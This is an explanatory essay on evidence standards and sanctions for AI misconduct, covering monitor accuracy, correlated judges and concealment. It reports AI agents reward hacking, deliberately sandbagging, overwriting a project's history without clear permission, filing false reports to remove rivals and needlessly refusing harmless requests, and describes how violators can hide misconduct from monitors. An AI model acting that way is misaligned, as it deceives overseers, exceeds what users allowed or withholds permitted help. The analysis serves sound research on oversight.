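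In the model, the best threshold can correspond to almost any probability of guilt. In the first row of the table above, a run that just reaches the threshold is only about 2% likely to be a violation. Demanding stronger evidence can also increase the number of honest parties that the enforcer sanctions, because more of them take up the useful activity and risk a mistaken sanction. With the evenly spread values of the example, this happens only if mistaken sanctions have already driven out more than half of the useful activity, so an enforcer with a reasonably accurate check doesn't need to worry about it much.

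### Monitoring, auditing and investigation

How an enforcer finds violations also affects how much evidence it should require. Kaplow compares three methods.

*Monitoring* means posting lookouts, such as police patrols, who notice a fraction of all acts. Its cost does not depend on how many acts there are. The condition above applies directly to monitoring.

*Auditing* means examining a random selection of acts, as tax authorities do. Parties respond to it exactly as they do to monitoring, but the enforcer pays for each audit, so its costs rise with the number of acts. Deterring a harmful act therefore prevents the harm and saves the expected cost of auditing the act. Deterring a useful act saves that cost too, and society is better off without the act if it is worth less than the cost. Both savings favour a lower evidence threshold. Automated review of an agent's logs resembles auditing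 in this respect if each review takes paid computing time.

*Investigation* begins when someone notices harm and does not know who caused it. Honest parties are then at risk only if someone else has done harm, so deterrence also protects them by reducing the number of investigations. This again favours accepting weaker evidence. Requiring stronger evidence can even lead to more innocent parties being sanctioned if it causes many more violations, because the enforcer then opens many more investigations and each can end in a mistaken sanction. Kaplow considers this plausible when the evidence threshold is already fairly high.

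These comparisons show which considerations each method adds, but do not establish that investigators should always accept weaker evidence than monitors. The methods suit different kinds of violation and have different costs. Lando argues that convicting the wrong person for a known crime leaves deterrence intact, but Garoupa and Rizzolli argue in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that such mistakes generally weaken it.

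### Which sanctions leave honest work worthwhile

A company that uses a coding agent faces two choices, whether to run the agent at all and whether to let it cheat. Let *g* be the largest gain from cheating that the enforcer wants to deter, and *v* the value of an honest run. Cheating does not pay if π × Δ*p* × *s* is at least *g*. Honest runs remain worthwhile if π × *p_B* × *s* is at most *v*. A workable sanction has to meet both conditions:

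*g* / (π × Δ*p*) ≤ *s* ≤ *v* / (π × *p_B*).

With *g* = 1, *v* = 0.3 and half of all runs examined, the limits are as follows.

| Threshold | Smallest sanction that deters | Largest sanction that leaves honest runs worthwhile | Expected cost to an honest run at the smallest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 26 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 444 | 0.01 |

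At an evidence threshold of 0.5, no sanction works, because any sanction that deters cheating also makes honest runs unprofitable. At a threshold of 1, the range of workable sanctions is so narrow that slightly misjudging the gain or the error rates would put the sanction outside it. Stricter thresholds require larger sanctions, but a much wider range of them works.

The audit rate appears in both limits, so it cancels when one asks whether any workable sanction exists. The answer is yes if

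*p_B* / Δ*p* ≤ *v* / *g*.

More frequent audits therefore cannot help an enforcer that has no workable sanction. It needs a better test or a higher threshold. With the weaker test, whose scores for violations centre on 1, the detection gap is largest at a threshold of 0.5, but no sanction works there. The threshold has to rise to about 1.4 before any sanction works.

The last column illustrates Kaplow's result that, under monitoring, an enforcer can raise the sanction and the evidence threshold together to keep deterrence constant while reducing the burden on honest parties. Becker argued for very large fines because they save on inspections. Kaplow's result gives a second reason for them, which applies even to minor violations. The result need not hold for investigation, or for auditing, where more honest activity means more audits to pay for. It also assumes that the party has enough to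 lose, since a sanction of 12.7 times the gain can't be fully imposed on a party that can lose only three times the gain.

Another remedy is to compensate honest parties for the errors. Chakraborty and McAfee's *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime* summarizes a 1986 paper by Ivan Png, who showed that when courts sometimes punish the innocent and sometimes clear the guilty, the right incentives require a subsidy as well as a penalty. Suppose an enforcer examines every run at a threshold of 1 and wants violators to pay 1 on average and honest parties nothing. It can charge 1.23 for each run it flags and pay out 0.23 for each run it clears. Honest runs are flagged 16% of the time, so their fines and payments cancel on average. An enforcer could get a similar effect by charging only for complaints beyond the number that noise alone would produce.

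Chakraborty and McAfee extend the idea to parties that benefit differently from the same conduct. If the parties are risk-neutral, a single payment schedule can work for all of them as long as the evidence distinguishes between patterns of conduct that should be charged different amounts. The weakness of such schemes is that they need accurate information, such as the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 25% instead of 16%, an honest run in the example would lose 0.14 on average.

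### Laboratory evidence on mistaken punishment

In Rizzolli and Stanca's second theft experiment, fining honest players by mistake led to more theft than failing to fine thieves when everyone began with €10. With other starting sums, failing to fine thieves led to more theft. Among players who began with nothing, 94% stole when half of the thieves escaped the fine. Among players who began with €20, 78% stole when half of the honest players were fined by mistake. The amount a player could lose affected theft more than the type of error did.

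Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, used a game in which honest conduct benefits others. Each member of a group divides money between a private account and a common pool that benefits everyone, and pays a fine on what goes into the private account. An 80% fine makes contributing to the pool the most profitable choice for the member, but a 60% fine does not. The experimenters introduced errors with a probability of 25% or 50%. In one condition even full contributors sometimes paid the maximum fine, and in the other those who kept their money sometimes paid nothing. Both kinds of error reduced contributions by about the same amount. Contributions fell more under the 80% fine, which the errors made too weak to deter, but they also fell under the 60% fine, which was already too weak.

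The results are less clear when the punishment is not a fine. *Hard labor in the lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018) reports an experiment in which 146 participants in Vienna could steal up to €5 from someone else. A "severe" procedure punished 90% of thieves and 50% of honest players, while a "lenient" one punished 50% and 10%, so the gap between thieves and honest players was 40 percentage points in both. The punishment was a fine for some participants and repeating a tedious computer task for others. Participants had earlier been willing to pay about €1.60 on average to avoid the task, and each person's fine matched the amount they would have paid.

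| Punishment | No sanction | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 66% stole | 57% stole | 56% stole |
| Tedious task | 75% stole | 63% stole | 49% stole |

The results with fines fit the model's prediction that only the gap matters, but the results with the task do not, since the severe procedure deterred significantly more theft than the lenient one. Expected cost alone cannot explain this, because a 40-point gap and a punishment worth about €1.60 add only about €0.65 to the expected cost of stealing €5. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that a severe procedure and an unpleasant task both express stronger disapproval of theft, but they claim only that this is consistent with their data. People who did steal took more when a sanction was possible, usually nearly the full €5. The punishment did not depend on the amount, so they had no reason to take less.

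When evidence is unreliable, letting people decide when to punish can be worse than having no punishment. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 participants play ten rounds of a common-pool game in groups of four. After each round, players could pay one unit to take three from another player, based on reports of each other's contributions that were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. Players punished more often when the reports were less reliable, though more mildly each time, and they punished many people who had contributed. Groups with 90% accurate reports ended up about as well off as groups without punishment, and groups with 50% accurate reports ended up worse off. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof, or even a ban on sanctions, are likely to be best when information is poor.

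In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found that third parties in a laboratory game were more willing to punish when the evidence was better, but neither the harm nor the size of the sanction affected their willingness. This is close to what the law requires of a jury, but Kaplow's condition would require them to consider the harm as well.

In the first four of these experiments, honest players could not avoid the risk of punishment by leaving the game. The experiments are therefore good evidence that mistaken sanctions weaken deterrence, but they do not measure how much useful activity people would give up to avoid such sanctions. Kaplow's evidence on such withdrawal comes from observational studies, such as those of doctors who avoid high-risk patients.

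### Fairness

Many people would reject a rule that sanctions a party only 2% likely to be guilty, whatever its effect on behaviour. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca describe one reason for considering wrongful punishment worse: a court that punishes someone for obeying the law contradicts the law itself, which letting a guilty person escape does not do.

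In one economic reply, Kaplow adds a social cost for every mistaken sanction and a benefit for every correct one, and finds that they could raise or lower the best threshold of proof. Stricter proof spares some honest parties, but it also changes how many harmful and useful acts parties commit, and so how many come before the court. Another reply is that caring only about the outcomes of cases leads to absurd results. Deterrence would count as bad because it leaves fewer guilty people to punish, and a court judged by its share of correct outcomes could improve its record by rounding up innocent people and acquitting them.

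Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) give an economic argument for the traditional preference for acquittal. Punishments such as prison are expensive and acquittals avoid that cost, so a society can reasonably lean towards acquittal even if it gives wrongful convictions no special weight. Kaplow argues that this doesn't follow in general, because requiring stronger proof may increase the number of people a court has to punish.

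The running example supports Rizzolli and Saraceno's view. Suppose that sanctions, like a shutdown, destroy value instead of transferring it, so the party's whole loss is also a loss to society. With the values in the first row of the first table, the best threshold rises from 1.4 to about 2.9, and a run that just reaches it is about 43% likely to be a violation, which is close to the civil standard. Useful runs are so common in the example that sparing them from sanctions matters far more than the additional violations that the higher threshold allows. The very weak proof in the first row was acceptable only because the model assumed that a mistaken fine causes no loss to society.

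Participants in the experiment by Markussen and colleagues would pay more to prevent mistaken fines than to prevent missed ones, but the difference was no more than their own expected income justified. This is weak evidence that people don't care about fairness beyond their own interests, because the participants were choosing which risks to face themselves, not what to do to someone else. The economic arguments also don't refute the view that each person has a right not to be punished on flimsy evidence. Such a right limits what an enforcer may do to an individual, even if ignoring it would produce better results overall. This objection is strongest for human defendants and the people who own or work for a company. Whether the right protects an AI system depends on whether that system can be wronged, but the users who would lose a useful service have interests of their own.

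### Needless refusals and unreleased systems

An AI model that refuses a harmless request resembles the doctor who turns away a risky patient. If evaluators penalize harmful answers but never refusals, refusing is the safe option for the model's developer. The model may then refuse to help a security engineer test their own network because the request looks like an attacker's. The developer would bear the penalty for a mistaken finding of misconduct, while the user gets most of the benefit of an answer. This matches the last row of the first table, where the enforcer should demand much stronger evidence. The enforcer could also count needless refusals as failures, so that refusing carries a risk too.

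A developer may also withhold a useful system or never build it. *Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity* (Immordino and Polo, 2008) models firms that must decide whether to invest in research before they know whether the result will be harmful, and uses genetically modified seeds as an example. A regulator later judges the product and may be wrong. When the only choice is whether to break a rule, as in the theft experiments, false positives and missed violations both encourage people to break it. In this model, however, false positives discourage research because a firm may lose the profit from a harmless product, while missed violations encourage it because a firm may keep the profit from a harmful one.

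In their model, if innovations are expected to benefit society on average before any research is done, the regulator should leave firms alone, because enforcement would discourage research worth more than the harm prevented. If innovations are expected to be harmful on average, the regulator should discourage research, but greater accuracy doesn't always help. If the regulator can separately reduce the errors of missing harmful products and condemning safe ones, it should spend only on catching more harmful products. An investigator following this policy would condemn a product at the first bad sign but clear it only after checking everything.

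For AI, this makes the standard of proof depend on a forecast that people sharply disagree about. Someone who expects new systems to be beneficial on average will want regulators to avoid false positives, while someone who expects a small chance of enormous harm may accept many of them. But if a regulator can tell in advance that coding assistants are mostly beneficial and that tools for designing pathogens are not, it can apply a different policy to each.

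## How accurate are evaluations of AI misconduct?

The worked examples used a test with known error rates. A real enforcer has to estimate those rates for the monitors that read an agent's logs, the language models that grade its work and the people who check both. Researchers published many such estimates in 2025 and 2026, and the accuracy they found ranges from very good to useless.

### Acts and dispositions

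Some evidence shows that a particular act occurred. If a coding agent deletes a database, the log contains the command, and if it hard-codes a test answer, the answer is in the file. Other evidence shows how a system tends to behave. Researchers usually get it by running the system many times in a constructed scenario. For example, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) used a simulated company that threatens to replace its AI email assistant, which can leak confidential documents.

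A penalty on an AI system for breaking a rule should be based on evidence that it broke the rule. The system cannot change its score in last month's scenario, just as a defendant cannot change past offences, so a penalty based on that score gives it no reason to comply today. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which restricts "character evidence" against human defendants.

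A developer chooses how to train a model and whether to release it. If a rule forbids releasing models that leak documents in test scenarios, a bad score is therefore evidence of the developer's own violation. A system's disposition is also the right basis for deciding whether to incapacitate it, because that decision depends on the harm it would do in future. But a system that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better in it than in real use.

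### Measured error rates

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand for reward hacking (getting a high score by evading the task's constraints) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). METR obtained the examples of explicit sandbagging by instructing a model to do it, and warns that the resulting sandbagging is often obvious.

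Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may run a command without asking the user. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized and on 1,000 simulated data leaks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands.

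BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much tougher external test of 253 actions from tasks that placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side.

| Evaluator and conduct judged | Basis for the true answer | Violations caught | Compliant acts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best monitors, reward hacking and sandbagging | Manual review | 80–90% | 5% |
| Classifier, real use by employees | Employee's objection or a later flag | 83% | 0.4% |
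| Classifier, simulated data leaks | Known by design | 94% | not measured |
| Classifier, planted dangerous commands | Known by design | 89% | not measured |
| Human testers, planted dangerous commands | Known by design | 14% | at most about 3% |
| Classifier, deliberately ambiguous tasks | Language model with human checks | 19% | 20% |

The first two rows are better than the test in the running example, which catches 84% of violations and flags 16% of compliant acts. The last row has no detection gap, so no sanction based on it would deter anyone. Some actions in that test never reached the classifier because the product allows routine edits automatically. Among the riskier actions that did reach it, the classifier caught 30% of violations and blocked 32% of legitimate actions, which is no better. BestHub is a weak source, but the contrast is plausible because the tasks were meant to be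 hard. Error rates depend on the cases as well as the check, so an enforcer that uses rates from easier cases will overestimate deterrence.

The 83% may also be too high for ordinary use. The set of 52 includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

Human testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The 3% in the table is the share of permission requests that ordinary users reject. Human approval gives a detection gap of about 11 points, which is a poor basis for any penalty.

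Monitors' accuracy also depends on the type of misconduct. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of which contained misbehaviour. Miss rates ranged from less than 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Open safety violations were the easiest to catch, while monitors often overlooked reasoning that a misleading hint had biased towards a wrong answer. When the researchers trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, but the trained model missed 86% of cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task.

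A simple classifier can be a better monitor than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim to have finished a task when the state of their environment shows that they have not. It reports that, for the same amount of human review, classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best model judge.

Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, an honest session of 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent. In Anthropic's product, a false alarm does little harm because the agent looks for another way to do the task. But a rule that shut down an agent at its first blocked action would punish more than half of such sessions.

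### Who checks the checkers

Every rate in the table depends on the cases being labelled correctly. METR estimates that 6% of the records it presumed harmless without a review are mislabelled. A perfect monitor tested on the presumed-harmless records would therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. For this reason, METR reports its monitors' accuracy only on the reviewed records.

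Many studies use a language model to label cases and then check a sample of its labels against human ones. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a model judge classified confirmed cheats by whether the agent's reasoning was deceptive, and it agreed with a human on 93% of 150 cases. That is good agreement, but the judge classified 30% of all the cheats as deceptive, while the human classified 24% of the sample that way. Judgements about intent are likely to be less reliable than judgements about whether a test file changed.

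Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with human annotators. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two AI judges from different companies that agreed on 94% of runs. Its human annotators concentrated on difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of the cases the annotators labeled, and the human label matched theirs in 18 of those 23. Disputed sanctions will probably involve difficult cases too.

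The most reliable labels come from planting the violation or checking the state of a system directly, but these cases may be unrealistically clear. Yang and colleagues kept an example of loophole-seeking only if two experts agreed that it was one, so their benchmark leaves out conduct that people would disagree about.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model completes 300 independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is about 1%. A model with that rate would commit about 10,000 violations in a million runs. In general, the bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

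The bound is higher if the check misses violations. With a check that catches 83% of them, 300 clean results allow a rate of up to 1.2%. The bound is higher still if the runs are not independent, and they often aren't, because evaluators tend to repeat the same scenario. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier. If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound for each model would be 0.4%. If every repetition just reproduced the first result, it would be 4%.

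Small samples also make the checks' error rates uncertain. A miss rate of 17% in 52 actions means about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In Ghosh's coding experiment, the language model flagged all 55 cheats, which supports a true-positive rate of at least 95% rather than 100%. An enforcer using such figures to set a sanction should use the less favourable end of the range, because a sanction slightly too small for the true detection gap may fail to deter anyone whose gain from misconduct is near the margin.

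### Combining several tests

In the running example, each test sanctions 84.1% of examined violations and 15.9% of compliant acts at a threshold of 1. Now let three such tests examine the same act, and let the enforcer impose the sanction if at least two flag it. If *p* is the chance that one test flags the act, and the tests err independently, the chance that a majority flags it is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

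The probability of being flagged is 93.2% for a violation and 6.8% for a compliant act. The detection gap rises from 0.683 to 0.865, and the residual violation rate falls from 49% to 35%.

| Evidence | Detection gap | Residual violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.683 | 49% |
| Three independent tests, majority rule | 0.865 | 35% |
| Three independent tests, average score | 0.917 | 31% |
| Three independent tests, any flag is enough | 0.592 | 56% |
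| Three tests with an error correlation of 0.56, majority rule | 0.763 | 43% |
| Three tests that share every error | 0.683 | 49% |

Averaging the three tests' scores works better than counting their votes, because a vote discards how strong each result was. Sanctioning an act when any one test flags it is worse than using one test alone, because this rule catches almost every violation but also flags 40% of compliant acts. Requiring all three flags leaves the same gap between the share of violations caught and the share of compliant acts flagged, because it flags few compliant acts but misses many violations.

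Anthropic's classifier uses a version of the unanimous rule. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks only what the first one flagged. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of the 52 unauthorized actions and flags 8.5% of ordinary ones, so its detection rate is about 85 points higher than its false-alarm rate. Adding the second stage reduces this gap to about 83 points, which slightly weakens deterrence. But it cuts false alarms by a factor of 20, which makes a much wider range of sanctions workable without driving out honest use.

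### When the tests make the same mistakes

The gain from combining tests depends on their making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

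effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the actual number. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The fifth row of the table applies that correlation to the running example. It assumes that the three tests give a single shared result 56% of the time and otherwise err independently,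 which eliminates more than half of the gain.

Neither study concerned misconduct, so the exact correlations may not carry over, but a similar pattern appears in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands. The classifier let 116 of them through, and the testers caught 6 of these, so adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

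*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across judges removes the errors peculiar to each one, but not an error they all make. It also cites a proof that the correlation between pairs of judges is not enough to determine how often all of them are wrong at once. An enforcer needs cases with known answers to measure that rate.

The problem is worse when the reviewer shares a base model with the system under review, and adding more reviewers built on that model may not help. If a coding agent treats a vague request as permission to delete files, a reviewer built on the same model may well do the same. The reviewer is then most likely to miss the violations that the agent is most likely to commit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds this pattern in the grading of answers. A judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made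 the same mistake, and it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider.

Models are also biased when they review their own work. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate code patches, some of which failed their tests. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a better rating than a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. If ratings follow the bell curves of the running example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 raises the violation rate from about a third to more than half. In another setting, where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, self-review made it five times as likely to approve the code. Telling a model that it had written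 the patch did not by itself produce the bias. The bias largely disappeared when models rated work by others, so a developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples could easily overlook it.

Mixing different kinds of evidence helps more than adding similar judges. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three best models was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of all eleven. For coding agents, *EvilGenie* (2025) suggests using tests that the agent has not seen as a first filter that needs little compute, before a model judge. Such tests give wrong results for different reasons than a judge does. However, some agents cheat and still fail the visible tests, and a check limited to successful runs would miss them.

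### Witnesses who anticipate the verdict

A separate problem is how to combine evidence across several alleged violations. Pei and Strulovici consider a defendant who committed each of two offences with an independent probability of 0.8. A court that requires a probability of 0.9 for a specific offence acquits on both charges, although the probability that the defendant committed at least one offence is 0.96. They show that pooling the charges, which some legal scholars recommend, can backfire when the evidence comes from witnesses who fear retaliation if the accused goes free.

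Suppose that an employer has two opportunities to break a rule, each visible to a different employee, and that the penalty is very large. In equilibrium, the court convicts only if both employees accuse the employer. If one accusation could lead to conviction, two would make it certain and the employer would never offend, so the court would not believe any accusation. The employer commits at most one offence, so an employee who sees it infers that the other has probably seen nothing. Accusing alone would bring retaliation and no conviction, so this employee is more likely to stay silent. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other saw something, which makes a false accusation safer. The reports become uninformative and offences become frequent, and adding more witnesses makes both problems worse.

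If the court treats each charge separately, the employer's decisions are independent of each other, and so are the employees' observations. As the penalty grows, accusations become highly informative and offences become rare. If the court has to pool the charges, a lower penalty can improve deterrence, contrary to Becker's case for very large fines. With a lower penalty, one accusation may be enough to convict, so the employer has less reason to stop at one offence. The employees' observations therefore tend to agree, which makes their reports more credible. Fewer employers offend, but those who do may commit more offences.

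The model applies most directly to employees of an AI company who each know of one skipped safety test. Automatic logs avoid the problem of employees fearing retaliation, but a developer that knows two flags are needed still has a reason to stop at one violation.

AI agents can also file false reports when these benefit them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents compete in three simulated settings and report each other's violations. Any report led to the reported agent's removal. Half of the agents came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. These agents filed false reports that eliminated rivals, though they had not been instructed to, and in two settings good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the third, where agents shared a fishery, the same model's reports were mostly accurate because it benefited from removing agents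 that overfished. The best remedy, which tracked each agent's past reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports, halved the false-positive rate at the same true-positive rate.

### Proving an error in court

An enforcer may be convinced that a violation occurred and still be unable to prove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls the chance of proving an error that did occur its *provability*. The paper assumes values of 0.78 for a remote reading of a medical scan, 0.80 for a limited legal matter, 0.82 for a statutory audit and 0.85 for a fixed-price software project. It then reduces them when the reviewer and the producer depend on the same base model:

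effective provability = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ).

Here θ₀ is the basic value, ξ measures how heavily the two depend on the same model, and κ is the share of AI errors they have in common. If ξκ is 0.4, the software project's provability falls from 0.85 to 0.51. It is becoming easier to check a claim that a review was independent. The paper cites a technique that makes random changes to the input and compares how the models' gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes, respond. This technique sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy.

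Requiring the enforcer to prove violations does not necessarily weaken deterrence much. In the running example with one test, suppose the enforcer can prove 80% of the violations it detects, and the proof requirement clears every compliant party. The true-positive rate falls from 84% to 67%, but the false-positive rate falls to zero, so the gap between the two is 0.673 and the violation rate barely changes. If the enforcer can prove only 51% of the violations it detects, the violation rate rises to 68%.

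The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act should help, but they apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions, for which legislators have postponed them until 2 December 2027. They generally would not cover a coding assistant. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which shifts the burden of proof but does not improve the record.

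Even a complete log may not show whether an AI failed deliberately or whether the user had authorized its action. METR notes that some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but mistook something the user said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the project's history. The log proves the agent did this, but a court would still have to decide whether the user had allowed it.

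## What happens when the party being tested adapts to the test?

A party that wants to break a rule can lower the true-positive rate, *p_H*, by spending money, time or computing power to make the violation harder to detect. *p_H* therefore depends on the party's effort as well as on the test and the evidence threshold, the only two factors considered so far. A larger sanction gives the party more reason to make that effort.

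### When concealment beats compliance

Suppose that concealment costs *c* and lowers the chance of a sanction for an examined violation from *p_H* to *p_C*. Concealing is then better than violating openly when

π × (*p_H* − *p_C*) × *s* > *c*.

Concealing is better than complying, which carries its own risk of a mistaken sanction, when

*g* > *c* + π × (*p_C* − *p_B*) × *s*.

A large enough sanction always makes concealment better than open violation. Whether it also makes compliance better than concealment depends on *p_C* − *p_B*, the detection gap that remains after concealment.

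Suppose the threshold in the running example is 1 and concealment reduces the violator's payoff by 0.1. In the table, partial concealment lowers the centre of the violations' scores from 2 to 1, so the enforcer sanctions 50% of the violations it examines instead of 84%. Complete concealment makes violations look exactly like compliance.

| Sanction | Violation rate, no concealment | Violation rate, partial concealment | Violation rate, complete concealment |
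|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% | 39% | 90% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

If concealment is complete, it lowers a violator's payoff by 0.1 and lets them ignore the sanction, so a sanction of 6 deters no more than one of 0.3. If it is partial, a larger sanction still helps, but each increase deters half as much as it would without concealment. A violator who prepares for the test might even look more compliant than honest parties who don't. Then *p_C* is below *p_B*, and a larger sanction encourages violations because it falls mainly on honest parties.

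Concealment also distorts enforcement statistics. At a sanction of 1.5, partial concealment raises the violation rate from 49% to 64% but lowers the number of violations punished from 21 to 16 per 100 opportunities. An agency that judged deterrence by its number of cases would wrongly conclude that deterrence was improving.

Criminologists use the term *restrictive deterrence* when sanctions change how offenders offend but don't stop them. Offenders may offend less often, less seriously or for a shorter time, or they may move to other times, places or methods (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016, *Advancing restrictive deterrence*). The criminologist Bruce Jacobs distinguished offending less often from developing "skills for evasion" (described in Guan and Lo, 2021, *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*). Offending less often reduces harm, but evasion may only make the harm harder to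 see. *Auto Theft and Restrictive Deterrence* (Jacobs and Cherbonneau, 2014) raises the possibility that evasion leads to more crime overall.

### Redesign after each sanction

A firm may also wait until a regulator catches it and then change the violation so that the regulator has to detect it afresh. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a repeated inspection game. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm chooses whether to do harm. After each sanction, the firm chooses whether to pay for a redesign. If there is a limit on the size of sanctions, the game has three equilibria:

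- *Full compliance*: the firm never does harm.
- *Harm until recognition*: the firm does harm until the regulator sanctions it, then stops.
- *Persistent redesign*: the firm responds to every sanction with a modified violation.

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the level of monitoring can determine whether the firm starts doing harm and whether it redesigns after being caught. The firm earns 1 a month from harmful conduct, the sanction is 4 and a redesign costs 2. If the regulator detects the current version with probability *d* each month, that version lasts 1/*d* months on average and earns 1/*d*. Starting to do harm pays if 1/*d* is more than the sanction of 4, which means *d* is below 25%. Redesigning pays if 1/*d* is more than 6, the sanction plus the cost of the redesign, which means *d* is below about 17%.

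| Monthly chance of detection | What the firm does | Months of harm | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Redesigns every time | All | 0.6 a year |
| 15% | Redesigns every time | All | 1.8 a year |
| 20% | Stops after the first sanction | 5 on average | 1 in total |
| 30% | Complies | None | None |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 15% triples the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where AI monitoring can end persistent redesign only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that amount, more monitoring may just create more work. The threshold rises if the firm also adopts AI and redesign becomes cheaper. In the simple version, cutting the redesign cost to 0.5 raises the required chance of detection from 17% to 22%, so a 20% chance no longer stops the firm. A larger sanction lowers the threshold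 if the firm can pay it.

Partial investment looks poor in this result because the simple version assumes that the regulator starts from scratch after each redesign. A regulator that learned from each case would catch the next version sooner. A related law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, treats the speed of this learning as central. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a new form of an old violation, and it predicts the same contest in phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the law is clearer than in antitrust.

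When people have to confirm what an AI monitor flags, false positives also take up time that reviewers could spend on real violations. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 acts are violations and that reviewers have time to check 100 flags. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of compliant acts produces 585 flags, so reviewers who choose among them at random confirm about 15 violations. Catching every violation would raise that number to 17, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 27. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection, and in this example it matters more.

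### Simulated firms and published audit dates

Clear rules make it easier to find the most profitable conduct that is still legal. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals. A rule limits risk, and each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. The paper compares five ways of writing and enforcing the rule.

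| Rules | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable and fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, updated when harm or clustering rises | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
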